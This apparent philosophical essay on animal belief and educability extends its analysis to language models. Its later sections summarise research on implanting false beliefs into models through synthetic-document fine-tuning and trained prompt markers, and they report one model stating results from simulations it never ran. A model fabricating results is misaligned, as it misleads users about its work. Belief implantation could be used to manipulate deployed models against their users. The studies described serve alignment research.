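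Stich's case against animal belief concerns content. In his example, a dog called Fido watches his owner bury a meaty bone in the yard and then digs in that spot. Stich argues that Fido knows too little about bones to believe that a meaty bone is buried there, although it is natural to say that he does. Fido has no idea what bones are for or where they come from, and he would take no interest in the tiny bones of the middle ear or the collarbone of a blue whale. A plastic bone with the right flavour could fool him, and nobody could explain the difference to him. We would not say that a person this ignorant about bones had beliefs about them. The same argument applies to meat, yards and burying.

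Armstrong hoped that generations of research would eventually reveal exactly what dogs believe. Stich replied that research could not give us the words to express those beliefs. Suppose psychologists could list exactly which geometrical and chemical properties make Fido treat something as a bone. Saying "Fido believes that there is an object with these properties in front of him" would be even less accurate than saying he believes there is a bone in front of him, because nobody could believe in an object with those properties without knowing some geometry and chemistry. Stich argued that we can put a creature's belief into words only if it shares a large network of related beliefs with us.

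Animals may therefore have states that work like beliefs but have no content that we can express. Stich saw problems whether or not we call these states beliefs. If we do, we must accept beliefs that seem to be neither true nor false, because we normally explain what would make a belief true by stating its content. We would also struggle to call any of the animal's inferences rational, because good inferences tend to lead from truths to further truths. If we don't call these states beliefs, we must also deny beliefs to people in the distant past or future whose ideas are sufficiently unlike ours. Having a belief would then depend on resembling us and would not help to explain behaviour. Stich thought that our ordinary concept of belief does not settle the choice, and that the same problem could arise for a machine. His answer to whether animals have beliefs, adapted from his young son, was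 "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." He expected a scientific psychology to keep the part of the concept that concerns how beliefs work and drop the requirement about content.

A state can be false even if we have no exact words for its content. This matters because losing truth and falsity would be a serious problem if beliefs are meant to fit the world. The encyclopedia describes the philosopher José Bermúdez's theory that true beliefs are those that lead a creature to act in ways that satisfy its desires. Bennett's formula, adapted from Braithwaite, is similar. Suppose Fido digs by the fence when the bone is by the gate. His digging would get him what he wants only if something of the right kind were buried by the fence, and nothing is. We can say that he is wrong about this without having a word for the kind of thing he wants.

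The philosophers Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals* (2020), reply that Stich holds reports of animals' beliefs to a stricter standard than we apply to people's. In an example they borrow, a boy called Davy comes home in tears after his first day at school, and his mother says he thinks Ms Sanchez is too strict. Her explanation works even if Davy hasn't learned his teacher's name. We also say that a three-year-old believes her uncle is coming tomorrow, though she could not define "uncle". No two people have exactly the same network of beliefs, so any report of someone's beliefs is approximate. If "he believes there is a bone by the gate" is approximately true of Fido, we can use it to predict where he will dig, and it will mislead only someone who concludes that he knows what bones are.

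This is a good answer to the demand for exact content and to Davidson's argument that nothing can have a belief about cats unless it has endless other true beliefs about cats and related things. If this requirement meant that people had to share nearly all their background beliefs, two people could hardly ever believe anything about the same cat.

Starzak and Newen also argue that we can know *that* an animal has beliefs before we know *what* it believes, because a pattern in its behaviour can show that it has beliefs even if no single action does. But the two questions may not be fully separate, since an observer who has found the pattern that Bennett looked for in a hunting animal already has a rough idea of the content of its states. Starzak and Newen admit that an observer may have to assume some content to identify the pattern, and they treat such assumptions as a guide to which animals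 to study more closely.

### Thoughts with parts

Fido might lack our concept of a bone but still have his own. Gareth Evans (1982) proposed a condition on having concepts, called the *generality constraint*. If a creature can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G, it must also be able to think that *a* is G. For example, someone who can think that the kettle is hot and that the soup is salty can also think that the kettle is salty. If she couldn't, her thought that the kettle is hot might not have separate parts for the kettle and for being hot. It might instead be a single signal, like a warning light that means "hot kettle".

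The philosopher Elisabeth Camp (2009) used the constraint to argue that few animals have thoughts with the structure that our descriptions suggest. If a dog can think that he is chasing a cat, he should also be able to think that a cat is chasing him, but on this objection he may not be able to.

It is hard to show that an animal cannot have a thought, rather than that it never has any use for it. Carruthers's *Invertebrate Concepts Confront the Generality Constraint (and Win)* (2009) defends a weaker requirement, that the parts of a thought must be able to appear in some other thoughts, but not necessarily in every possible combination. This seems more reasonable, since most people can make little sense of the thought that Tuesday is salty. Starzak and Newen similarly require that a creature be able to represent one object as having different properties, and different objects as having the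 same property. Their example is Alex, a grey parrot that the psychologist Irene Pepperberg studied. Alex could distinguish five colours, four shapes and three materials, and could classify a single object as red, as round and as wooden. With a separate signal for each combination, he would have needed 60 signals, but with separate categories he needed only 12.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker objected to the idea that an animal's thought must have parts matching the words in our "that" clause, because our everyday talk about animals' beliefs would then be much more speculative than it is. Andrews and Radenovic go further and question whether beliefs are inner representations at all. They argue that if beliefs are not, researchers need different methods and should begin with how animals live in their natural and social surroundings. Bennett's account does not depend on settling this, because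 he relied on patterns in behaviour. But structure in an animal's states would help to explain how it can be educable. If one part stands for a tree and another for what the animal has found there, what it learns about one tree can affect how it treats others.

Stich had earlier argued, in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), that beliefs combine freely in inference, while the states involved in early vision do not. Suppose a woman is reading a book. Her visual system uses the small difference between the images in her two eyes to work out how far away the page is, so some state in her registers how large the difference is. Her optician has told her that if the difference is over a certain amount, she is holding the book too close. If she *believed* that the difference was over that amount, she would conclude that the book was too close. But the state in her visual system does not lead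 her to that conclusion, because the rest of her thinking has no access to it.

This test seems to conflict with Bennett's view of animal belief. According to the encyclopedia, he allowed in *Linguistic Behaviour* that a dog might believe both that there is a cat in the tree and that there is an animal in the tree, but denied that the dog could infer one from the other. He thought that if animals drew logical inferences from any of their beliefs, they would have to draw them from all of them, which is absurd. If belief also required free inference, his view would imply that no animal has beliefs.

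The argument that animals do not draw inferences is not very convincing. As Stich said in 1979, people do not draw every conclusion that their beliefs support, and even a belief that would have been useful can slip their minds. An animal might draw an inference only when it wants something that the conclusion would help it to get. If Fido believes that scratching at the door will make his owner open it, and that he can reach a bone once it is open, he may infer that scratching will get him a bone. He can do this without drawing conclusions from everything else he believes. But the contrast with early vision depends on whether a piece of information is available to only one process or to many, not on whether animals use logic.

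### Using the same information in different ways

Starzak and Newen make this kind of availability central to belief. Following the philosopher Kim Sterelny, they describe beliefs as *decoupled*, meaning that they are not tied to any one response. Harry's belief that the sun is shining may send him to the beach if he wants a tan, or keep him at home if he is afraid of skin cancer. By contrast, some ants carry dead nest-mates out of the nest when they smell oleic acid. If we know that such an ant has detected the acid, we can predict roughly what it will do without knowing what else it registers or wants. The philosopher Ruth Millikan called states like the ant's *pushmi-pullyu* representations, because they register how things are and direct a response at the same time.

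Learning does not rule out such states. When a predator approaches its nest on foot, a piping plover pretends to have a broken wing and lures the predator away. Plovers can learn that particular people who have come close before are harmless. But once a plover in this situation has identified something as a predator, the display is its only response. Learning has changed what triggers the display, but the bird still can't use the information for anything else.

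A press release about the work, which Neuroscience News reprinted as *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020), lists four criteria for belief:

- The animal has information about the world that does more than trigger an automatic reaction.
- It can combine the same piece of information with different motivations to produce different behaviour.
- The information has an internal structure, so the animal can process parts of it separately.
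- The animal can recombine those parts in new ways, and doing so leads to flexible behaviour.

The article itself groups the conditions differently and includes one that the list omits. An animal with beliefs must be sensitive to new information, group together new information about the same object or kind of situation, and adjust its states in light of new evidence. This condition is the closest to Bennett's educability.

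Starzak and Newen, like Bennett, treat belief as a matter of degree. The more ways an animal can use and combine a piece of information, the more belief-like its state is. Some of an animal's states can therefore be more belief-like than others. Vervet monkeys' information about eagles, snakes and leopards is closely tied to a different escape response for each predator, but they can use what they know about one another's social relations in many ways.

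### Evidence from rats, chimpanzees and dogs

Starzak and Newen's main example is experiments in which rats searched for food in a maze with eight arms. Rats can learn that if they find ordinary food in one arm in the morning, there will be chocolate in a different arm at midday. To learn this, they need information about the kind of food, the place and the time of day. Work by the psychologist Jonathan Crystal and his colleagues also suggests that rats can treat one maze as two problems, each involving three of the arms, and ignore the remaining two. These results are good evidence that the rats' information has parts, but weaker evidence that they use it flexibly, because they always want food and always get it by running down an arm.

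An earlier experiment by Mark Packard and James McGaugh (1996) better distinguished information about a place from a fixed routine. They trained rats to find food in a cross-shaped maze, always starting from the same arm and turning in the same direction. Then they started the rats from the opposite arm. A rat that had learned where the food was would now turn the other way, whereas a rat that had learned only the turn would end up in the wrong arm. After about a week of training, most of the rats went to the right place. After another week, most repeated the turn. But when the researchers temporarily silenced a brain area involved in habits, the well-trained rats went to the right place again. They still had the information, although a routine had taken over their behaviour. An observer who sees only a practised response could therefore easily underestimate what an animal has learned.

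The press release also describes Nicola Clayton's experiments on scrub jays, which provide more evidence of different motivations. A jay eats the food it finds when it is hungry and hides it when it has eaten enough. If it gets hungry again within a few hours, it looks first for the worms it has hidden, which it prefers to peanuts. Once enough time has passed for the worms to go bad, it goes to the peanuts instead. If a rival was watching when it hid the food, it later moves the food somewhere else. In a version Clayton ran with Anthony Dickinson (1998), some jays always found fresh worms because the experimenters had replaced the old ones. These birds kept looking for worms even after a long delay, so the other jays switched to peanuts because they had learned that worms go bad, not merely because time had passed.

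Claudio Tennie, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello (2010) presented chimpanzees with a peanut at the bottom of a tube that was too deep to reach into. The chimpanzees could get the peanut by carrying water in their mouths and spitting it into the tube until the peanut floated up. Few discovered this unaided. More succeeded after a demonstration of the whole solution, and those that only saw a person pour water into the tube from a bottle did just as well. The chimpanzees that saw the bottle could not solve the problem by copying the person's movements, so they had to use what they had seen the water do and get the same result in a different way.

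For dogs, Starzak and Newen rely on two border collies. One, Rico, could fetch about 200 objects by name. Juliane Kaminski and her colleagues (2004) put an unfamiliar toy among familiar ones and asked for it using a word Rico had never heard. He usually brought the new toy, apparently because he already knew the names of the others. John Pilley and Alliston Reid (2011) gave the other dog, Chaser, random combinations of commands and toy names, such as telling her to take one toy or touch another with her paw, and she did the right thing to the right toy. She could not have done this if she had learned each request as a single signal. As with the rats, this is evidence of structure more than of different motivations, since Chaser may have wanted the same thing each time, perhaps praise or a game.

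None of these experiments alone shows that an animal meets all four criteria, and Starzak and Newen often combine evidence about different abilities of the same species. The best evidence that a single piece of information serves several desires comes from the jays, but it would be useful to know whether they can use their knowledge of hidden worms for purposes unrelated to storing food.

### A creature that can do only one thing

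To compare these tests with Bennett's, imagine a bird whose only intelligent behaviour is finding grubs in dead wood, while fixed reactions control everything else it does. It may start pecking because of holes in the bark, a certain smell or a faint scratching sound. If it finds the wood empty, it stops. After many failures, it learns that scratching in birch trees usually comes from beetles it can't eat. When the clues conflict, it taps on the trunk and listens, and it taps more often when it has less evidence. But it uses information about grubs only to decide where to peck. It never stores grubs, leads its chicks to them, or avoids a good tree because rivals will be there too.

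The bird satisfies the unity condition, at least in the version Bennett adopted after Peacocke's criticism, because the many clues that make it peck have nothing in common except that they are evidence of grubs. It does less well on some other tests.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Educability | Passes | It gives up on empty wood and learns which clues to trust |
| Inquisitiveness | Passes | It taps more when it has less evidence |
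| Language and the concept of belief | Fails | It has neither |
| Content that we can express exactly | Fails | It shares too few of our beliefs about grubs and trees |
| Generality constraint | Passes in a small range | It can connect any tree with any clue it knows, but perhaps with nothing else |
| Free combination in inference | Mostly fails | Its information about grubs combines only with other information about where to peck |
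| Flexible use | Fails | The information serves one desire and one kind of behaviour |

Davidson's test and the demand for exact content don't help us compare the bird with other animals, because a fox, a rat and a jay would fail them too. The flexible-use test does distinguish the bird from a jay, and Bennett's own account explains why. A belief affects behaviour only in combination with a desire, so the same belief should lead to different behaviour when the desire changes. When the grub-hunting bird is full, it just stops pecking. It might still register that there are grubs in the tree but not want them, or it might no longer register anything about the tree. "There are grubs here" and "peck here" fit almost everything it does equally well. Its tapping counts slightly in favour of "there are grubs here", because it looks like an attempt to find something out, but it could also be an attempt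 to settle where to peck. If the bird also hid grubs when it was full and led its chicks to them, we would have much better reason to think it had information about grubs and not just a tendency to peck.

The bird might fail because it has never needed to use the information in another way. An observer could find out by giving the information a second use. Suppose she arranges for a larger bird to attack the first bird, but only at trees where a smell reveals grubs. If the first bird then also avoids trees where it hears scratching or sees the right kind of holes, it must be connecting the attacks with grubs, and its information about grubs was available for other purposes all along. If it avoids only trees with the smell, and would have to learn about the sounds and holes separately, then each clue probably led to pecking without giving the bird any more general information.

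Flexible use cannot replace educability, though. Imagine a jay that behaves like Clayton's but follows only rules built in by evolution. It eats, hides or moves its food as its motives change, so it can use information about where a worm is in several ways. But it can't learn anything about worms in general. If it moved to a cold place where worms stayed fresh for weeks, it would still go to the peanuts after a few days, no matter how many fresh worms it found. Unlike the grub-hunting bird, this jay uses information flexibly but can't learn which clues to trust.

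Starzak and Newen think an observer must check whether an animal can learn, to rule out a built-in routine, and then whether it can use what it learns in new ways. Their criteria therefore require more than educability. They do not require inquisitiveness, because an animal can be sensitive to new information without ever looking for it.

If belief comes in degrees, it varies along more than one dimension. The grub-hunting bird is better at correcting its errors, but the built-in jay can do more with what it registers, so there may be no fact about which is closer to having beliefs.

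## Do trained systems revise what they represent?

A language model in use is partly like the built-in jay. It can use one piece of information to answer a question, write a recipe or correct a program, but its weights usually stay fixed, so using the model doesn't change the network. Unlike the jay, it got its abilities through long training, and whatever enters its context can affect what it does next. Whether it is educable therefore depends on what we count as the learner.

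### Which system is the learner?

If the learner is the network together with the program that trains it, then it changes a great deal in response to examples. It also learns which clues to trust, since the network comes to respond to different features of its input. But most models have stopped learning in this way by the time anyone uses them. They are then like the injured fox, who hunts well because of what she learned but can't learn anything new.

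The network on its own, with fixed weights, is not educable. Given the same text, it computes the same probabilities for what comes next, no matter how often its predictions have been wrong.

The answer changes again if we count the context as part of the learner. Suppose an agent is repairing a program and reads in the program's log that the disk is full. It starts deleting old files, checks the disk, finds it half empty, and stops. The agent has withdrawn its registration of the disk as full in response to contrary evidence. If the log is wrong several times, the agent may start checking whatever it reads there, and will then have learned which clues to trust. Its weights haven't changed, but its input now includes the log's past errors.

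No creature can revise everything about itself. The rules that strengthen or weaken connections between an animal's neurons may stay the same all its life, and we still say that the animal learns. So the fact that one fixed calculation leads from everything in the context to the next action doesn't by itself show that this agent is just a frozen animal with a very long stimulus.

A more serious limitation is that the agent's distrust of the log disappears when the run ends. A program can prevent this by saving a note that the log is unreliable and adding it to the context of the next run. The agent can then go on distrusting the log for months. In that case the system that has learned includes the note, because a copy of the same network without it would trust the log. If the weights kept changing during use, the agent could stay distrustful without a note.

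An experiment on consistency also suggests that the context is part of the learner. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three language models for the probabilities of future events, such as a film getting a rating of at least 95 per cent. The events were related, so the answers had to be consistent with each other. Someone who gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its not happening would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that returns exactly 1 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, nearly all the models gave answers open to a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios. When the same questions were asked in one conversation, this fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

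The network does not seem to use one consistent set of probabilities across conversations, although a single conversation can contain one. Some of the inconsistency may be noise, since a language model's output is usually partly random. Filbry and colleagues recommend that agents keep an explicit record of their beliefs from one conversation to the next. The best candidate for the learner during use is therefore the network together with its context and any stored memory. When the weights change, the learner is a larger system that includes the training program.

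### False facts in the weights

Researchers can change what a model represents by training it further, and then test how far the change reaches. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims. These included claims about events before and after the model's training data ended, subtle technical falsehoods (such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane), and egregious ones (such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law).

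Their main method was *synthetic document fine-tuning*. For each claim, another language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the claim for granted. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this method with two others. One was to state the claim in a system prompt, the instructions at the start of a conversation, using the most persuasive of 20 versions. The other was mechanistic editing, which directly alters the weights that link a subject to a fact about it.

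One of the claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to advise on safety in commercial kitchens, and to estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens get. Both the fine-tuned and the prompted models generally used the false claims in tasks like these, though less reliably when the claims were egregious. Mechanistic editing mostly failed. Training on paraphrases of a single description, instead of on varied documents, worked about as well for direct questions, but the model then used the claim much less in other tasks.

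When the researchers told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, prompted models often abandoned the claim, while fine-tuned models usually kept it. Fine-tuned models also kept the claim through four rounds of argument with another language model. Letting models reason for longer made almost no difference, and they changed their position partway through their reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

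To test whether the fine-tuned models were only pretending, the researchers told an ordinary model to *pretend* that a claim was true, then put both models in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. The pretending model was much more likely to give the true answer, but the fine-tuned model usually went on using the false claim if it was subtly false or concerned an event before the end of its training data. This is a good test by the standards of belief–desire explanation because the potential harm gives a model a reason to drop a pretence but is not evidence against the claim.

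Some implanted claims differed from ordinary knowledge. A simple probe for truth classified most of them as true, but a probe trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods in a smaller model detected most of them. It missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers point out that the difference might come from the style of the documents rather than from disbelief. The egregious claims showed clearer signs of not being believed. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law would use it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text.

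Whether any of this is revision depends on why the weights changed. Slocum and colleagues began every training document with a warning that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, the warning also explained which parts were false. The warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others, even though the models easily recognised the documents as untrustworthy when asked. Attributing the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or none made no difference.

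So the documents changed what the models represented whether or not they were good evidence for it. A person can also remember a claim and forget that its source was unreliable, but we would not call that a good example of revising a belief. However, the effect of training depended partly on what the model already represented, since the researchers could implant a false claim more easily when the model had assigned it a higher probability beforehand.

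The resulting state can still be a belief. Bennett allowed that a belief might arise in an odd way, as in Credam, if it combined with desires and other beliefs to produce behaviour. An implanted claim about cakes that affects oven code, safety advice and a maintenance budget meets much of this condition. The experiments therefore support the claim that networks have belief-like states more strongly than the claim that training revises those states in response to evidence.

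### Why an edit is hard to judge as revision

Philosophers have long asked how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new, and researchers who edit language models have often tried to solve the same problem. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve difficulties with this. In a typical experiment, researchers make a few adjustments to a model's weights so that it completes "The Space Needle is in" with "London". A person who heard that the Space Needle is in London would want to know who said it and whether it was a joke. The edit provides no source or other evidence, so it is unclear how much else the model should change.

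Even a clear new claim can leave open which other beliefs should change. Suppose we learn that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They might both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and philosophers disagree about how to decide which possibility is closest to the world as we know it. Two rational agents may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence because they started with different beliefs. A surprising answer from an edited model might therefore show that it reasoned badly, or only that its other beliefs differed from ours.

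It may also be unclear whose beliefs the edit has changed. A network trained on the writing of millions of people can write like many of them, and some researchers think it only simulates agents and has no beliefs of its own. An edit might affect how it writes as one sort of person but not as another. Hase and colleagues reply that later training for truthful and consistent answers may give a model its own beliefs, though they say nobody knows to what extent it does.

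To get a definite standard, they built an artificial world with 100,000 facts, some of which made others more likely. For example, where a person had studied affected their likely job. They trained a small network from scratch on sentences about this world and fitted a separate statistical program to the same data. After each edit, this program could calculate exactly how probable every related fact should be.

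In one case, researchers edited a network's answer about which university a woman called Grace Stone Coates had attended. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the network did not make this change. Overall, the edited network nearly always gave the new answer to the question it had been edited on, but when the edit should also have changed the answer to a related question, the network gave the correct new answer only 1 per cent of the time.

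This failure is striking, but it may be weak evidence about larger models. The network had only 83 million weights, and it gave inconsistent probabilities to logically related sentences even before the editing. It also learned each new fact from a single sentence. The models in *Believe It or Not* did much better after training on thousands of varied documents, but the language model that wrote those documents had already worked out many of the new facts' consequences and included them. The trained models may therefore have learned some of these consequences from the text rather than inferring them.

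### How should evidence in the context change a model's confidence?

Evidence in the context is easier to judge, because we can say what it is and how strongly it counts. Suppose a woman is 0.7 confident that her key is in her coat. She pats the coat and feels nothing. If the key were there, she would feel nothing one time in five, because the coat is thick. If it were not, she would feel nothing four times in five, and the rest of the time she would mistake a lighter for the key. Feeling nothing is therefore four times as likely if her belief is false as if it is true.

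Bayes' rule gives the confidence she should have afterwards:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false).

Her confidence was 0.7, so her odds were 7 to 3. Multiplying by 1/4 makes them 7 to 12, so her confidence should fall to 7/19, or about 0.37. If it fell only to 0.6, she would be ignoring most of what she had learned, and if it fell to 0.05, she would be forgetting that she had good reason to look in the coat.

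*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran et al., 2025) measured how closely language models from five families followed Bayes' rule when given evidence in their context. The models had been trained only to predict text, with no later training to be helpful or truthful. Larger and more capable models followed the rule more closely.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* reports a more demanding sequence of experiments. The first task tested whether models could get the right answer. Each model had to identify a protein from a series of measurements, and the proteins were invented so that it could not rely on anything it had read. It received the starting probabilities of eight kinds of protein and the probability of each result for each kind. It then chose experiments, saw the results, and stated its new probabilities. The second task, a game of twenty questions about animals,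 tested whether a model's answers were consistent with each other. The standard came from the model's own judgements of how well each answer in the game fitted each animal.

Without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering), all five models soon departed far from Bayes' rule in both tasks. By the end, they gave the correct protein or animal a probability more than 30 percentage points lower, on average, than a program that followed the rule and chose its own experiments. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but were far too confident in it or not confident enough.

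The three models that could reason did much better when they were allowed to. On the simpler protein problems, they came very close to the exact answer however many experiments they had seen. In the animal game, one model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. On harder protein problems that have no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified simulation as the method needed, but then reported results from simulations it had never run. Once the researchers let it execute code, it wrote and ran a suitable simulation and did about as well as the ideal program.

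These calculations are impressive, but the protein task resembles an exam question. A student can work out the probability that a patient in a textbook has measles without believing anything about any patient. The animal game is closer to revision because the model has to keep its own estimates consistent as it learns more, and the models did worse at it. The results also support counting the context as part of the learner, because with the same weights, the model updated badly when it had to answer at once and much better when it could first write down its working.

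Good choices do not guarantee accurate beliefs, either. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) makes this point about two models trained on a task that requires updating beliefs. One model's internal representations were closer to Bayes' rule than the other's, but more accurate beliefs, as read by probes, did not go with better choices in either model. The probes could not show whether those beliefs affected the choices.

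### When should a model give way?

Suppose a friend asks the woman whether she is sure that her key is in the coat. If he would be just as likely to ask whether or not it was there, his question is only pressure, and she should stay 0.7 confident however often he repeats it. But if he asks only when he has seen a key somewhere else, the same question is evidence, and she should become less confident.

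Language models tend to agree with their users, which is called *sycophancy*. *BASIL* (2025) proposes a test for it based on Bayes' rule. The test treats the probabilities a model states when asked as its beliefs, and compares how they change with how the rule requires them to change. By this standard, a model can reasonably change its answer after a user objects, but it errs if it moves further than the objection warrants.

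Most tests of pressure do not make this comparison. Slocum and colleagues count resistance to challenge as a sign that a model really believes a claim, but a belief that nothing can shift is a poor example of educability. They trained a model to believe that Kansas voters had passed a 2022 amendment to remove abortion protections from the state's constitution, by 52 per cent to 48. Voters had actually rejected it. The objection from a second model was that so narrow a result could not have had immediate legal effects. This is a bad argument, since a narrow majority is still a majority, and the trained model was right not to give way to it, although its belief was false.

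In another test, the researchers pointed out well-known facts that conflicted with the implanted claims. The fine-tuned models often kept the claims and replied vaguely that the matter required a nuanced understanding. This is more like the man who decides the laboratory is part of the plot to poison his well.

Fine-tuned models moved much more when the context contained a web search that had apparently returned a detailed account of the truth, and they often gave up the false claim. But an ordinary model shown a search result that supported the false claim moved about as far in the wrong direction. The researchers reasonably took this to show that models are highly sensitive to authoritative text, whatever its content. The symmetry is not itself a fault, because two people who are equally confident of opposite things should move equally far when they see equally strong evidence against their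 views. The test recorded which side an answer supported, not how confident the model was, so it could not show whether the models moved too far.

Training can shape what a model treats as authoritative. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a model to believe any claim placed between special markers in its context. They trained it on documents about thousands of false claims, putting each claim between the markers before the documents that assumed it was true, and then tested it on new claims. On simple questions, the original model acted on such a claim without mentioning its source in 9 per cent of its answers. This rose to 65 per cent after training with 100 claims and to 86 per cent after training with 10,000.

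In effect, the model had learned to rely on the text between the markers, because during training that text reliably indicated the assumptions of the document that followed. By changing the weights, training changed how the network responds to its context.

The researchers also tested these beliefs by having a user ask the model whether it was sure and then say that authoritative sources contradicted it. The model stood by the claim more often than the original model did, but less often than models that had learned one particular claim through fine-tuning. The test combines a bare challenge with a report about other sources, which is some evidence if the user is honest, so we cannot tell how much each affected the results.

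Sutradhar and Roger counted it as a failure if the model attributed a claim to the prompt, because they wanted the model to treat the claim as its own knowledge. But remembering the source helps with revision, as it did for the woman recovering from her fever. A model that outputs "according to the facts provided" still has the information it would need to drop the claim if the prompt turned out to be unreliable.

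### Valiant's educability and the choice of what to believe

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant (2024), in *The Parameters of Educability*, uses Bennett's word for a different and much more demanding ability. He wants to explain how humans, alone among living species on Earth, could create advanced civilisations, and to describe what machines might usefully do. An educable system in his sense can do three things:

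- It can learn from examples and generalise to new ones. Valiant defines this by his earlier theory of *probably approximately correct* learning, which requires the generalisations to be accurate and the calculations to remain practical as the problem grows.
- It can take in explicit instructions, such as a recipe or a computer program, and carry them out.
- It can combine what it has learned in either way, perhaps at widely different times, and apply the combination to a new situation.

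It must also be able to represent several objects and the relations between them at once, in something like human working memory, and to use arbitrary names for things.

A fox who learns to distrust a scent is educable in Bennett's sense but not in Valiant's, because nobody can teach her a recipe. Bennett wanted to say what raises registration to belief, so he emphasised change in the light of experience. Valiant wanted to describe the power to acquire and use knowledge, and he stressed that his definition gives a system no way to check whether what others teach it is true. A system could therefore be highly educable in his sense and accept every falsehood it was taught.

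For this reason, he argued, any system that takes in information from its surroundings on its own needs a *belief choice* policy for deciding which information may change its behaviour. The policy might depend on the source, as when people trust a teacher, or on whether a new claim fits what the system already believes. He distinguished this from *belief verification*, in which the system checks the claim more directly against memories, new examples or experiments.

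He described experiments in which two adults give a child different names for an unfamiliar object. Children up to age three tend to believe the more familiar adult, even if that person has named other objects wrongly. By five, they have learned to judge a source by its record, and they prefer a relative stranger who has been more accurate. The vervet monkeys did something similar when they stopped responding to one caller's false alarms, so animals that are not educable in Valiant's sense can still have a simple belief choice policy.

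This adds something to Bennett's account, which is mostly about an animal's own experience. The fly-catcher can learn from eating drifting specks that they are often bark. A language model learns nearly everything from what others have written and usually cannot check it firsthand, so learning which clues to trust largely means learning which sources to trust.

Valiant thought that current AI systems generally do not have to manage this themselves, because people choose the examples they learn from. That is broadly true of training, and the experiment with warnings suggests what happens when people choose badly. The model learned most of the false claims even though every document carried a warning that it was not to be trusted. Valiant's point is less true of an agent that searches the web, since nobody has selected what it will find. The trained-in markers and the strong effect of search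 results show that models do respond differently to different sources in their context. They do not show whether models learn from a source's record of mistakes, as the five-year-olds do. An experiment on that would test Bennett's educability more directly than most of the experiments so far.

### Does training only shape behaviour from outside?

One might object that a trained network never really revises anything, because its trainers decide what counts as success and adjust its weights until it behaves as they want. Hase and colleagues object more specifically that a network learns to predict text from a fixed collection of data, and that later training rewards truthful answers according to a fixed set of human judgements. Neither task requires the network to take in new information as the world changes, so they see little reason to expect a few more adjustments of the same sort to lead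 to rational revision. They do mention one sign to the contrary, a finding by other researchers that models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from sources that have proved useful for predicting later data.

In its general form, the objection would apply to animals too. An experimenter decides when a rat gets food for pressing a lever, and a shock to a sea slug's tail strengthens connections the slug did not choose to strengthen. We still say that both animals have learned. On Dretske's view, what matters is that an inner state has gained control of a movement because of what it indicates. Training can likewise give control of a network's output to a state that correlates with some feature of the input.

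The rat differs from the network in two ways, however. It wants the food and learns a way to get it, whereas the network may not be trying to achieve a high training score. The reason for a change in the network's weights may therefore belong only to its trainers, much as the reason for a gazelle's leaps need not be the gazelle's own. The rat can also learn without the experimenter, for example by finding out where the grain is if it escapes to a barn. A network separated from its training program cannot change its weights at all, and this seems a better reason to deny that the network itself learns in this way than the fact that somebody else arranged the training.

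The objection is also much weaker against revision in context. When the agent finds that the disk is half empty and stops deleting files, no trainer is adjusting anything. Training gave the agent the ability to respond this way, but the rat likewise had no part in the evolution that gave it the ability to learn.

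## Do trained systems seek information they lack?

An agent that checks the disk more often when its log has been unreliable is seeking information it lacks. If it finds the disk half empty and the user then decides to make a backup instead of freeing up space, it shouldn't have to check the disk again. We can test any trained system the same way, by checking whether it seeks information in proportion to its uncertainty and whether it can use what it finds, even for a new goal.

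### Curiosity as a reward

Reinforcement learning works badly when rewards are rare. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching one room of a large maze, it may never get there by chance, so it has no success to learn from. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues addressed this in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) by giving the agent an extra reward whenever it failed to predict the result of its own action.

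In their design, one network chooses actions. Another reduces each image the agent receives to a short list of numbers, called its features. A third predicts the features of the next image from the current features and the chosen action. The curiosity reward is

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where s′ is the next image, φ(s′) is its actual features, and φ̂(s′) is the prediction. The double bars measure the distance between the two, and η is a constant that sets the size of the reward. A perfect prediction earns nothing, and doubling the error quadruples the reward.

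The researchers used features because an agent rewarded for errors in predicting raw images might watch leaves blowing in the wind forever. They trained the feature network to work out which action the agent had taken between two successive images. Leaves don't help with this task, so training doesn't push the network to represent them. With no reward from the game, a curious agent got through a large part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* It then explored later levels faster than an agent starting from scratch.

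In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, mostly video games. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the agents learned to score points and stay alive. A half-broken wall is hard to predict, whereas losing brings back the complete wall, which the agent has seen many times.

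### The noisy television

The same researchers also built an environment to show how curiosity can go wrong. They first placed a reward in the last room of a nine-room maze. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while curious agents usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. The curious agents now learned much more slowly, although in long runs some still learned to reach the reward consistently.

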